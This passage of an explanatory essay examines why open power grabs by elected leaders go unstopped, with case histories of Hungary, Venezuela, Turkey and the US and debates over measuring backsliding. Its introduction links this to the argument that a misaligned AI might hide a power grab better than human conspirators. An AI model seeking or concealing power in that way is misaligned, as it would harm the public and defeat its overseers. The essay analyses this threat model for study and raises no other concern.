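# Power grabs in plain sight: why executive aggrandizement and self-coups go unstopped, and what this implies for AI

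## What an open power grab is and what it takes to stop one

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by the people who govern it. Typically a president or prime minister who won a fair election is responsible, and much of it happens in public. Parliament passes a law, the government appoints new judges, voters approve a new constitution in a referendum, and the newspapers report all of it. After some years, the leader (whom researchers call the incumbent) is very hard to vote out.

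Political scientists have spent the past decade asking why opponents so often fail to stop power grabs they can plainly see. If open power grabs often succeed, being good at hiding one may matter less than it seems. This bears on some people's argument that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, is more dangerous than human conspirators because it could hide a power grab better.

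### Backsliding, aggrandizement and coups

The usual classification of democratic backsliding comes from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which defines it as any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because this definition is very broad, Bermeo divides backsliding into six varieties.

| Variety | What happens | Trend as of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
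| Coup d'état | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the sitting executive | Falling |
| Executive coup, or self-coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution in one sweep | Falling |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise early elections | Rising as a share of successful coups, from 35 to 85 percent after 1990 |
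| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader removes checks one by one, by legal means | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day | Rising |

A military coup replaces the person at the top, while self-coups and executive aggrandizement leave that person in place with more power. A self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish) is sudden and illegal, whereas aggrandizement happens step by step and mostly within the law. Each step either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a decree from a freely elected official, so the incumbent can always claim a mandate.

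Ecuador under Rafael Correa is a good example. In 2007 Correa asked voters for an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent said yes; 64 percent approved the text the following year. Correa persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and do its legislating instead. New rules followed on licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the legislature, and in December 2015 that legislature voted to end presidential term limits. Poverty fell sharply over the same years, which helps to explain the votes. (Correa had announced before the vote on term limits that he would not run in 2017, so the story is less tidy than the list of measures makes it look.)

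To avoid false alarms over ordinary disputes about district boundaries or voter registration, Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, proposed using the term "backsliding" only where at least two of three things get worse: competition for office, participation, and the accountability of those in power. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, avoid the popular word "erosion" because it suggests a natural process, when somebody is choosing each step. They call anyone able to block the incumbent a "restrainer", which could be the voters, a court, a legislature, a rival party, or the leader's own party.

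### How common it is, and how anyone knows

The widest count comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Those 44 countries hold 41 percent of the world's population. To be listed, a country must lose a total of more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy through small yearly declines.

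The figure of 44 overstates the number of relevant cases, since 16 of those countries were already autocracies and have only become harsher. The other 28 started as democracies, and 15 of them no longer are. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only in the latest two reports, so their declines may continue. The countries on the list also declined in different ways. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso and Myanmar, and some scholars blame the legislature for Peru's decline. Still, Nord and colleagues describe executive aggrandizement as the typical process of the last 25 years.

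Executive aggrandizement is usually slower than a self-coup, but there is at least one large exception. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds courts, legislative oversight and civil liberties to elections, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. A decline of that size took more than four years in Hungary and about a decade in India and Turkey. Since 2000, only six one-year drops in any country have been larger than the American drop in 2025. Five of them came from military coups and the sixth from the self-coup in Tunisia.

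The average country's level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1995. When countries are weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level, because several of the most populous countries have declined.

Some political scientists doubt that much of this backsliding is real. Most of the scores rest on experts' answers to questions such as whether an election was free and fair. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) instead uses facts that need little judgement. Little and Meng reason that leaders muzzle the press and pack the election commission to stay in office, so if backsliding were spreading, incumbents should be winning more often and by more. But ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders came up against a term limit 234 times. They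 made a serious attempt to get round it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend over time. One indicator, the number of journalists in jail, did get worse, but the number murdered fell.

Little and Meng offered two possible explanations for the gap. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that experts notice but election results do not reveal, or the experts may have become more pessimistic after years of alarming news coverage. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, but it assumes that each coder's standards stay the same from year to year. Little and Meng thought that growing pessimism probably explained at least some of the gap.

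Replies came quickly, several of them from people who run the indices. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, objected that supposedly objective measures also involve a lot of judgement. They also found no tendency for V-Dem experts to lower their earlier scores when they revise them. Gorokhovskaia, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), responded for Freedom House, which publishes a rival index, to the suggestion that American politics had coloured the experts' view of other countries. She pointed out that most Freedom House analysts work outside the United States. Weitzel and colleagues took a middle position in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They used observable facts to predict what the expert indices should show, and found stasis or, at most, a modest decline, later and milder than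 the one in the indices themselves.

Little and Meng responded in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. They welcomed the checks for bias but pointed out that none of them tests for a drift in everybody's standards at once, the bias they had proposed. They also asked again why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened all these protections, a question nobody has answered well. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) has since returned to expert pessimism, and *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) has proposed a different account of what "objective" should mean here.

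Democracy seems to have declined modestly worldwide, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Exact counts are unreliable because the indices agree poorly about change. Waldner and Lust report an average correlation of only 0.33 between five measures of backsliding, whereas measures of how democratic a country is at a given moment correlate at about 0.85. But explaining why open power grabs succeed depends on clear cases rather than the world average, and the clear cases are not in dispute. Even Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid.

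### What a leader can hide

"Hiding a power grab" can mean hiding an act, hiding the pattern that several acts form, or hiding the intent behind them.

Coup plotters and ballot-stuffers need to hide the act itself, because exposure can ruin the plan. Executive aggrandizement mostly does without that kind of secrecy, since a law has to be published to have effect. (Only mostly: Grillo and colleagues describe one model in which presidents also gain power through informal channels that the public only partly sees.)

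People can miss a pattern even when every act in it is public. Bermeo noted that changes to electoral commissions or registration procedures may seem too arcane to bring anyone into the streets, and that piecemeal changes therefore meet only "fragmented resistance". Judges object to one measure and journalists to another, and the government dismisses each group as a special interest. Even specialists, who have expertise and a questionnaire that ordinary voters lack, read the same public record differently. Little and Meng report that when V-Dem's coders answer the same question about the same country, the standard deviation of their answers is typically 20 to 25 percent of the scale.

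Intent is harder still to establish. Bermeo pointed out that healthy democracies change their election and media laws all the time, so a change proves little about its author's purpose. An innocent explanation is often available, and sometimes it is partly true. Protests, hostile media, legislators and judges had driven each of Correa's three elected predecessors from office early, and a president in that position has defensive reasons to want a tamer press and Congress. Some supporters of such changes sincerely expect them to make democracy more inclusive.

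A self-coup is much more obvious. Suspending the constitution is a single act that nobody can mistake for routine legislation, so the leader can dispute little except the motive.

### From knowing to acting

Suppose twenty households share an apartment building and elect a chair to run it. Over a year, the chair moves the annual meeting to a weekday morning, replaces the outside auditor with a cousin, and requires ten signatures instead of three to force a new election. A notice of each change goes up in the lobby.

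Detection is learning that an act has taken place, which here only requires reading the notices. Recognition is understanding that, because of the changes together, the residents can no longer easily remove the chair. A resident can detect every change without recognising this, because the weekday meeting, for example, looks like a scheduling matter.

Even if all twenty households have privately worked this out, they don't yet have common knowledge of it. That would require everyone to know it, everyone to know that everyone else knows it, and so on. The family on the third floor can't rule out that the neighbours are happy. If somebody explains the problem to the whole building at the summer barbecue, each household learns that the other nineteen know about it too, even though nobody learns anything new about the chair.

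That may still not be enough. The chair decides whose boiler gets repaired first, and if only four residents sign a petition, the chair just learns which four households to punish. Each resident will sign if nine others will. This is a coordination problem, because resisting is worthwhile only if enough others resist too. Common knowledge makes the problem easier to solve by giving each resident some reason to expect others to sign, but it does not force anyone to sign first.

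### A simple test

The choice that each resident faces can be put in one line. The formula is this reference's own simplification and leaves out a good deal. Resisting pays when

p × V > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that enough others will join in, V is the value of what success would save, and c is what the person loses by resisting, whether or not the effort succeeds. If V is 10 and c is 3, the person resists only if p is above 0.3. Someone who puts p at 0.2 stays home, because 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3. If p rises to 0.5, the expected gain is 5 and the same person resists.

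The general formal model that Grillo and colleagues use to compare theories is similar. In it, a restrainer who opposes the incumbent's move suffers a loss c and defeats the move with probability q, so opposing is worthwhile when q times the harm avoided is greater than c. But q stands for the strength of a single restrainer, such as a court, whereas p is a belief about what other people will do. Such beliefs can fall or rise sharply overnight without any change in the strength of the two sides.

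The test overstates a strictly selfish person's reason to resist. If ten neighbours are going to sign anyway, an eleventh gains just as much by not signing, so a selfish person would count only the chance that their own signature decides the outcome, which is much smaller than p. The test fits people who would feel they had let the others down by not signing, or who think their own example matters.

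Scholars have offered four broad explanations for why open power grabs succeed, each involving a problem with a different part of the inequality.

If people do not recognise what is happening, they underestimate V. A resident who thinks that only the meeting time is at stake might put V at 2, which is less than the 3 they would lose by acting, however many others join. If people see what is happening but cannot act together, everyone puts V at 10, but p is low. On the view that many voters accept the power grab, V is small for them because they gain from the incumbent's rule. A supporter who would lose 10 in democratic protections under the power grab, but 8 in favoured policies by changing sides, has a V of only 2.

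Removing the incumbent saves the supporter's protections, worth 10, but loses the policies, worth 8, so the net V is 2. This can be true of a supporter who has not been fooled and who cares about democracy.

The remaining explanation, which mainly concerns c, is that opponents lack the means to resist or use them badly. If protesting means losing a job rather than an afternoon, and c rises from 3 to 8, then p has to exceed 0.8 for someone to join. Once c passes 10, people won't join even if they are certain that others will. The categories overlap, since when an opposition's leaders are in prison, c is higher and a crowd is less likely to turn out.

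Better information helps people who have misjudged V, but it does little for people who know the facts and are either waiting for their neighbours to act or happy with the incumbent.

### Why people do not react in time

Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski have put the central puzzle sharply: how can a disaster arrive by gradual steps when the people it will hurt are able to watch each step, and yet do not react before it is too late? (Part of their own answer is that voters who like the incumbent enough consent knowingly.)

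The test shows why small steps work and why they ought not to. If the loss of 10 is split into five steps worth 2 each, and resisting means giving up 3, anyone who weighs each step on its own will never resist, even if everybody else's support is guaranteed, and will eventually lose the whole 10. Anyone who put p above 0.3 would have resisted a single seizure of all 10.

But a resident who looks ahead and expects all five steps should treat the first as a threat to the full 10, and so needs a p of only 0.3 to resist. Suppose that resistance can save what is left but cannot win back what has gone, and that c stays at 3. After one step there is 8 left to save and p must exceed 0.375. After two steps the threshold is 0.5, and after three it is 0.75. After four, no p is high enough, because only 2 is left. In practice the thresholds would probably rise faster, because an incumbent who has captured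 the courts can usually make resistance harder, which raises c. Waiting makes resistance a worse bet at every stage, yet people who have every reason to expect the next step often wait anyway.

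## The public record in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey

In Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, somebody nearly always raised an alarm, usually within weeks and quite often before the measure passed, which makes waiting harder to excuse. But some of the first steps had support from across the political spectrum, and in 2010 European officials applauded a Turkish reform that looks much worse now.

Many of the European warnings came from the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Commission's opinions are public but not binding.

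### Hungary, 2010 to early 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote. The electoral system they had inherited gave them 68 percent of the seats, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution without anyone else's consent.

| Date | Step and legal form | Who objected, and how soon | What opponents did |
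|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2010 | Constitutional amendment stopping the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, weeks after the court struck down a retroactive tax | Opposition parties and constitutional lawyers, within days | Voted against, with too few seats to matter |
| Dec 2010 | Media law creating a regulator whose members parliament picks by two-thirds vote for nine years | The media-freedom representative of the OSCE, Europe's main election-observing body, on the draft in September; the European Commission in January | Newspapers ran protest front pages; parliament made small changes in March |
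| Apr 2011 | New constitution, by two-thirds vote and without a referendum | Venice Commission, three weeks before the vote; European Parliament in July | Socialists and greens boycotted the vote |
| 2011–12 | Laws enlarging the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 judges and cutting other judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Venice Commission and European Commission, within months | Won in the Constitutional Court and the EU's top court, after others had filled many of the posts |
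| Dec 2011 | Election law with fewer seats, new districts and no second round | Opposition parties, before the vote | Green MPs chained themselves to parliament's gates; tens of thousands marched in January |
| Mar 2013 | Constitutional amendment cancelling the authority of the court's earlier rulings | Heads of the Council of Europe and European Commission, days before the vote | Activists occupied the courtyard of Fidesz's headquarters |
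| Nov–Dec 2018 | Friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to one foundation; a decree exempted the merger from competition review | Journalists' groups and opposition parties, within days | Challenged the decree and lost in the Constitutional Court in 2020 |

The warning about the constitution came unusually early because the Hungarian government had asked for advice on three technical questions. The Venice Commission had no draft when it wrote its *Opinion on Three Legal Questions* (2011), but it still criticised the tight timetable and the limited room for debate. The governing parties had introduced their text on 14 March, and they passed it five weeks later, on 18 April.

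In its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), the Venice Commission criticized the constitution's extensive use of "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The constitution refers to them more than 50 times. Many countries use such laws for matters like election rules, but Hungary's also covered family policy, taxation and pensions. A later government that won 60 percent of the seats on a promise to change the basic rules of the pension system could not keep that promise, despite its ample majority. The Commission concluded that "the principle of democracy itself is at risk", because the more policy is put beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, the less an election can change.

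In an interview with an Austrian newspaper that same month, Orbán himself said he wanted to tie the hands of the next government, and of the ten after it, on economic matters.

But someone looking for a reason to wait could have found one in the same opinion. The lawyers welcomed a constitution founded on democracy and the rule of law, and noted that several other European constitutions had inspired it. They also reported being told in Budapest in May that the majority and the opposition would work together on the follow-up laws. The two sides did not cooperate on the election law of December 2011. In 2014, at the first election held under that law, the governing alliance's share of the list vote fell to 45 percent, but its share of seats barely changed, at 67 percent.

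The European Parliament narrowly endorsed the Venice criticisms in July 2011, by 331 votes to 274 according to Diritti Comparati's *The new Hungarian Constitution and Europe*. Fidesz still belonged to the centre-right group, the largest in the chamber, and most of that group voted against. Later majorities were larger. Members voted 448 to 197 in September 2018 to open the EU's procedure against states that endanger its basic values, and 433 to 123 in September 2022 to call Hungary an "electoral autocracy". Orbán had won four elections in a row by the time of the 2022 vote.

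Hungarian voters had a harder time reading the early warnings than foreigners did. In *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee complained that the country had held no meaningful debate on the June opinion and that no official Hungarian translation existed. The committee and two other groups compared government politicians' claims about the opinion with its text. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission's opinion*, some of those claims were misleading enough to give the public a false idea of what the opinion said. So the criticism was public, but many people would have learned of it only through the government's account.

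The Hungarian government kept introducing new measures until the April 2026 election. In December 2023 parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate organisations and people suspected of serving foreign interests. A year later it redrew the electoral map and cut Budapest's seats from 18 to 16. Still, in early 2026 most independent pollsters had Fidesz behind a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had come from Fidesz's own circles.

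### Venezuela, 1999 to late 2026

Nearly everyone in Venezuela wanted something like Hugo Chávez's first steps, so it is hard to describe them as a trick. When he took office in February 1999, few Venezuelans trusted the courts. A United Nations survey the year before had found that 0.8 percent of the population had confidence in them. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004), which is otherwise severely critical of Chávez, records that presidential candidates of all parties had promised to clean up the judiciary and that even his adversaries supported the effort at first.

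| Date | Step and legal form | Who objected, and how soon | What opponents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Dec 1999 | Referendum, elected constituent assembly, and a new constitution that 72 percent of voters approved | Members of the old Congress, within months | Campaigned for a no vote |
| Aug 1999 | Constituent assembly declared a judicial emergency and ended judges' security of tenure | The Supreme Court's president, within a week | She resigned, and said the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered |
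| May 2004 | Ordinary law enlarging the Supreme Court from 20 to 32 | Human Rights Watch, within a month | Pressed on with a recall referendum in August and lost it |
| Feb 2009 | Referendum ending term limits, 55 percent in favour | Opposition parties, before the vote | Campaigned against, having narrowly won a similar referendum in 2007 |
| Jan 2016–Mar 2017 | Supreme Court rulings that put the opposition-led legislature in contempt and then took over its powers | Opposition at once; the attorney general within two days of the last ruling | Four months of street protest |
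| May–Aug 2017 | Decree in May calling a new constituent assembly, which took over lawmaking in August after an election in July | Opposition at once; the company that ran the voting machines, within three days of the election | Boycotted the election and held their own unofficial vote |
| Jul 2024 | Electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected without publishing results by polling station | Opposition, within hours | Collected and posted copies of the tally sheets |

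The emergency of 1999 had a stated purpose and written limits. A commission could suspend judges who had seven or more complaints against them, who faced a criminal investigation, or whose wealth did not fit their salaries, and it removed hundreds within months. The decree, which is in the case archive of CEJIL, a human-rights law organisation, also ended sitting judges' legal job security and invited them to compete for their own posts. The competitions were supposed to produce a new and more secure judiciary, but the Supreme Court later suspended the programme, which left many judges without tenure. By 2004 the court was dismissing some who had decided politically awkward cases, and it needed no further legislation to do so.

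The law of May 2004 was a much plainer move. The Supreme Court was then split. People in Caracas told Human Rights Watch that the opposition camp held a majority in the chamber that dealt with elections, while Chávez's camp held the constitutional chamber. The new law added 12 seats and let the National Assembly fill them by simple majority. If the existing 20 justices had been divided ten against ten, 12 new allies would have given Chávez's camp a majority of 22 to ten. The law also let the Assembly annul the appointments of sitting justices.

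Non-specialists could have spotted all of this. On 18 June 2004 the New York Times published Forero (2004), *Venezuelan Leader Braces for Recall Vote*, which warned that the enlarged court might rule on the August recall if the result was close. In July Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers about Venezuela's Court-Packing Law* (2004) reported that the government had begun to apply the law. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) had been publicly stating its own concerns about Venezuela since 1999.

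When Human Rights Watch raised its concerns about the 2004 law with the attorney general, the Supreme Court's president and one of Chávez's allies in the legislature, each promised that those in charge would show restraint. Human Rights Watch replied that the rule of law cannot depend on the restraint of the powerful. Officials also pointed to their opponents' conduct. Parts of the opposition had backed a military coup that removed Chávez for two days in April 2002, and a general strike that cost billions of dollars in oil revenue followed. The Supreme Court then failed to convict alleged participants in the coup. Upside Down World's *Smoke and Mirrors*, a defence of the government, weighs the precedent set by a court full of Chávez's supporters against that set by a court that excuses an attempted coup, and argues that no government could have lived with the second. It concedes that the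 2004 law might damage judicial independence in future. A Venezuelan who accepted that argument could know every detail of the law and still think it justified.

The later steps were different in kind. After the opposition won two-thirds of the National Assembly in December 2015, the government could no longer pass the laws it wanted, so it used the enlarged and loyal court to bypass the legislature. When the court took over the Assembly's powers in March 2017, the attorney general, until then a government loyalist, called it a break in the constitutional order. The court withdrew part of the ruling within days, but the Assembly did not get its powers back.

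The United States captured Maduro in January 2026, and the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with an interim mandate of 180 days. The mandate ran out on 3 July, nine days after a twin earthquake that killed more than 2,500 people, and MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that it was unclear what would follow. Jurists quoted in Lombardi (2026), *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela*, said the constitution required her to leave and the state to call elections, but she stayed. By September, pressure for a presidential election timetable was growing (Espinoza, 2026, *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado*). Opposition leader María Corina Machado returned to the country in late October after ten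 months abroad. Days later, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date, saying that a sequence of objectives mattered more than the calendar (MercoPress, 2026, *I am the right person*).

### Turkey, 2007 to late 2026

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had good reason to feel threatened in 2007. The army published a warning on its website against the party's candidate for president, and the Constitutional Court then annulled the first round of the parliamentary vote that would have elected him. The AKP responded by proposing that voters elect the president directly.

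| Date | Step and legal form | Who objected, and how soon | What opponents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2007 | Referendum on direct election of the president, 69 percent in favour | Secularist parties, before the vote | Campaigned against |
| Sep 2010 | Referendum enlarging the Constitutional Court and the council that appoints judges, 58 percent in favour | Main opposition parties, during the campaign | Two parties campaigned against; the main Kurdish party boycotted |
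| May 2016 | Constitutional amendment lifting the immunity of MPs facing prosecution | The pro-Kurdish HDP, before the vote; Venice Commission in October | The leader of the CHP, the largest opposition party, called it unconstitutional and supported it |
| Jul 2016 onward | Emergency decrees dismissing more than 100,000 public employees after a failed coup | Council of Europe officials, within days; Venice Commission in December | Sued, mostly without success |
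| Jan–Apr 2017 | Constitutional amendments creating an executive presidency, 51 percent in favour | Opposition in parliament at once; Venice Commission a month before the referendum | Campaigned, then disputed the count |
| Mar 2025 | Arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on corruption charges | Opposition and European governments, the same day | Mass protests; the CHP made him its presidential candidate |
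| Nov 2026 | Further prison sentence and political ban for İmamoğlu | Opposition, who denied the charges throughout | Appeals against earlier bans were still pending |

Turkey's 2010 referendum is harder to classify. The package contained real improvements to civil rights, and it weakened a judiciary that had spent years banning parties and blocking elected governments. The European Commission called it a step in the right direction, and many Turkish liberals voted for it under the slogan "not enough, but yes". Followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, then Erdoğan's allies, gained a great deal of influence over the new judges' council. When the two camps fell out a few years later, the government set about taking back control of the council. Opposition parties had warned in 2010 of a political takeover of the courts, but ordinary voters had no obvious way to tell whether to trust their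 judgment or the Commission's.

By 2017 there was much less room for that kind of doubt. That year's constitutional amendments abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president control over ministers, decrees and the budget. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017) describes how parliament passed them. Eleven members were in custody at the time of the vote. The constitution requires a secret ballot, but several supporters held up their white voting papers in front of television cameras before dropping them in the box. Opponents alleged that somebody had collected the unused papers afterwards to work out who had defected. Debates ran from the afternoon until the next morning, but the parliamentary television channel stopped showing them at seven in the evening, and the rest was broadcast online. The amendments got 339 votes and needed more than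 330.

The country was also under a state of emergency. Police broke up a protest outside parliament on the first day of debate, and the next day the governor of Ankara banned public demonstrations for 30 days. The commission counted twelve European constitutions that forbid amendments during an emergency, but Turkey's does not. The CHP said it would take the breach of secrecy to the Constitutional Court, then decided not to.

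The lawyers' conclusion reached the Turkish public before the referendum. The Council of Europe warned of a "one-person regime" five weeks before the vote, in a press release of 10 March, *Proposed constitutional amendments in Turkey would be a "dangerous step backwards"* (2017), and Hürriyet Daily News printed the phrase in *Turkey's proposed charter shift weakens democracy*. The Turkish Ministry of Justice replied publicly in its *Press Release of the Ministry of Justice on the Venice Commission's Report*. It objected that the rapporteurs had sent their draft only five days after visiting Ankara, and accused them of repeating the views of people hostile to Turkey. The European Union called the concerns serious but also recognised Turkey's sovereign right to choose its system of government, according to EU Reporter's *EU says Venice Commission comments on concentration of powers raise serious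 concerns*.

Erdoğan won the referendum by less than three percentage points, after the electoral board decided during the count to accept ballots that lacked an official stamp. Nearly half of voters chose no, even under emergency rule and with very lopsided media coverage, which suggests that much of the Turkish public noticed the power grab.

İmamoğlu took Istanbul from the AKP in March 2019. The electoral board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by a far larger margin. He then became the person most likely to beat Erdoğan in a presidential election. Police detained him on 19 March 2025, a day after Istanbul University cancelled his degree. Turkish presidents must have a university degree. On 18 November 2026 a court sentenced him and eight others to two years and one month in prison over a CHP leadership vote in 2023. He already faced bans from 2022 and 2025, more than six years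 of prison sentences, and a corruption trial with more than 400 defendants that opened in March, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026). The court acquitted another defendant in the leadership case, the mayor of İzmir, who had meanwhile moved to the AKP, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası* (2026). The acquittal proves nothing on its own, but other opposition mayors will have noticed it. The verdict could also allow Erdoğan's supporters to take control of Istanbul, according to The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026).

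### What stayed out of sight

The laws were public, but much of the work that made them effective happened in private. Some of it surfaced years later, usually because an insider fell out with the government.

Eladio Aponte Aponte, a former justice of Venezuela's Supreme Court, fled the country in April 2012 and gave a television interview. He described weekly meetings in the vice-president's office where officials and senior judges agreed how to handle cases, and said that Chávez had telephoned him personally. He was facing allegations of links to a drug trafficker, so he had his own reasons to talk. Unlike the 2004 reform that Human Rights Watch had criticised, the telephone calls were not on the public record.

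Turkey's equivalent is a recording that leaked in February 2014. During the mass protests of summer 2013, Erdoğan, then prime minister, had called a television executive and asked him to take an opposition leader's remarks off the screen. Erdoğan confirmed that he had made the call. Viewers in 2013 could see that the news was tame and may have guessed why, but they could not have proved it.

Media ownership was the least clear part of the record in Hungary. Népszabadság, the largest opposition daily, suddenly stopped printing in October 2016, and its owner blamed financial losses. Within weeks, a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's, had bought the publisher. Two years later, the owners of several hundred outlets gave them to a single foundation on more or less the same day, each as a private donation. No document has shown that the government arranged this, though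 few people in Hungary believe the owners acted independently. Journalists also discovered in 2021 that somebody had infected Hungarian reporters' phones with Pegasus, a spying program sold only to governments.

In Venezuela's 2024 election, the electoral council withheld detailed results that election law required it to publish. The concealment largely failed because opposition volunteers had collected printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines. These showed their candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. Maduro still began a new term in January 2025.

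The evidence of intent varies a lot. Orbán told a gathering of supporters in September 2009 that Hungary could have one dominant political force for the next 15 to 20 years, and a weekly printed the speech two months before the election that brought him to power. Erdoğan's aims in 2007 are much harder to establish, because the army was threatening the government, and a leader who only wanted protection from it would have proposed much the same referendum.

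### The United States since 2025

Whether the United States belongs with these countries is disputed, but the comparison predates Donald Trump's second term. *Democratic Decline in the United States*, written during his first, compared events in America with the sequence of events in middle-income countries that had lost their democracies. It looked mainly at how social polarisation and divided political elites weaken support for democratic institutions, and did not try to test a single theory.

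*U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, published in August 2025 by McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, is a qualitative comparison of the administration's methods and pace in the first months of the new term with those of elected leaders in other backsliding countries. The general pattern looked familiar to them, with an executive gathering power at the expense of the institutions meant to check it. The speed and the number of fronts were unusual, but they judged that the damage had not gone as deep as in the worst cases abroad, where leaders had had many more years. Similar methods do not show that the outcome will be the same, and the comparison sets only seven months against Orbán's fifteen years.

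Carothers has since argued, in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* (2026), that democratic erosion is undercutting four elements of American power and that the effects will probably last. He is less gloomy about democracy worldwide. In *When Institutions Fail, Protest Becomes the Last Line of Democratic Defense*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, he said that the wave of backsliding had slowed somewhat and that the guardrails had held in many countries.

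Experts' ratings of American democracy fell quickly, both in the V-Dem data already described and in surveys by Bright Line Watch. This group of political scientists regularly asks hundreds of their American colleagues to score the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 67 after the November 2024 election, 55 by February 2025 and 54 that September. Most of the fall therefore came within the first few weeks of the term, when the president had announced a great deal and the courts had ruled on very little of it. The experts may have recognised the pattern early, or they may have been scoring what they feared would come next. Little and Meng's doubt about expert judgement applies here too.

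The Trump administration rejects this whole description. Trump won 312 electoral votes and just under half of the popular vote in 2024, after openly promising to bring the federal bureaucracy under control. The Constitution places executive power in the president, and Trump concluded in a February 2025 executive order that officials at supposedly independent agencies must answer to the president because voters cannot otherwise hold them to account. On this view, dismissing such officials makes government more democratic. The administration's supporters add that Congress wrote the emergency laws the president relies on, and that the real abuse of power was the prosecution of Trump in 2023 and 2024.

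The US Supreme Court has sided with the administration in some cases. In May 2025 it let the president's removal of members of two labour boards stand while their cases continued, and in June it limited the power of single judges to block a policy nationwide. It has also ruled against the administration in major cases. In December 2025 it refused to let the president deploy the National Guard in Chicago, and in February 2026 it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise sweeping tariffs.

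Orbán, Chávez and Erdoğan all started with an electoral mandate and a lawful procedure, but so do leaders who go on to govern normally, so neither can settle the argument. The differences in legal means are more informative. Orbán could rewrite the constitution with his own party's votes, and Chávez and Erdoğan could do it with a referendum. To amend the US Constitution, a president needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. Trump has had to work through orders, dismissals and contested readings of existing law, which are quicker than an amendment but easier for the next president to reverse.

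## The view that people do not recognise what is happening

People can read a published law without recognising its purpose. On one account of why open power grabs succeed, most people know roughly what the government has done but think it is a court reform or an overdue update to the election rules. They would object if they understood, but they underestimate what they stand to lose (V in the earlier test). The Turkish liberals who voted yes in the 2010 referendum fit this account well. Many followed politics closely but still helped Erdoğan's allies gain influence over the courts.

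### Laws that look ordinary

The law professor Ozan Varol named the idea in *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015). After the Cold War, rulers who openly jailed opponents or cancelled elections began to lose aid, trade and reputation. Varol argued that ambitious leaders responded by using tools that every democracy has. They sue critics for libel instead of closing newspapers, and prosecute rivals for tax evasion instead of sedition.

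These tools are hard to object to because they have honest uses. An opposition politician convicted of tax fraud may really have cheated. The abuse is that prosecutors leave the government's friends alone, and noticing this requires comparing many cases that most people never hear about.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar who has studied Hungary for decades, put more emphasis on the election that comes first. *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes leaders who win fairly and then use their mandate to rewrite the law, by lawful means, until little constrains them. An earlier article by Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate", because the leader stitches it together from rules that work well enough in the countries they come from. When critics attacked one of Hungary's new rules, officials could often name a respectable democracy with a similar one, so anyone who checks the rules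 one at a time may find nothing wrong.

In Poland, for example, the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, passed a series of laws on the courts. Some were copied from Hungary, according to Bodnar's *Polish Road toward an Illiberal State*. One law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. Many people retire at 65, and the change would remove some judges who had begun their careers under communism. If an independent body had chosen their successors, the court would have become younger and little else would have changed.

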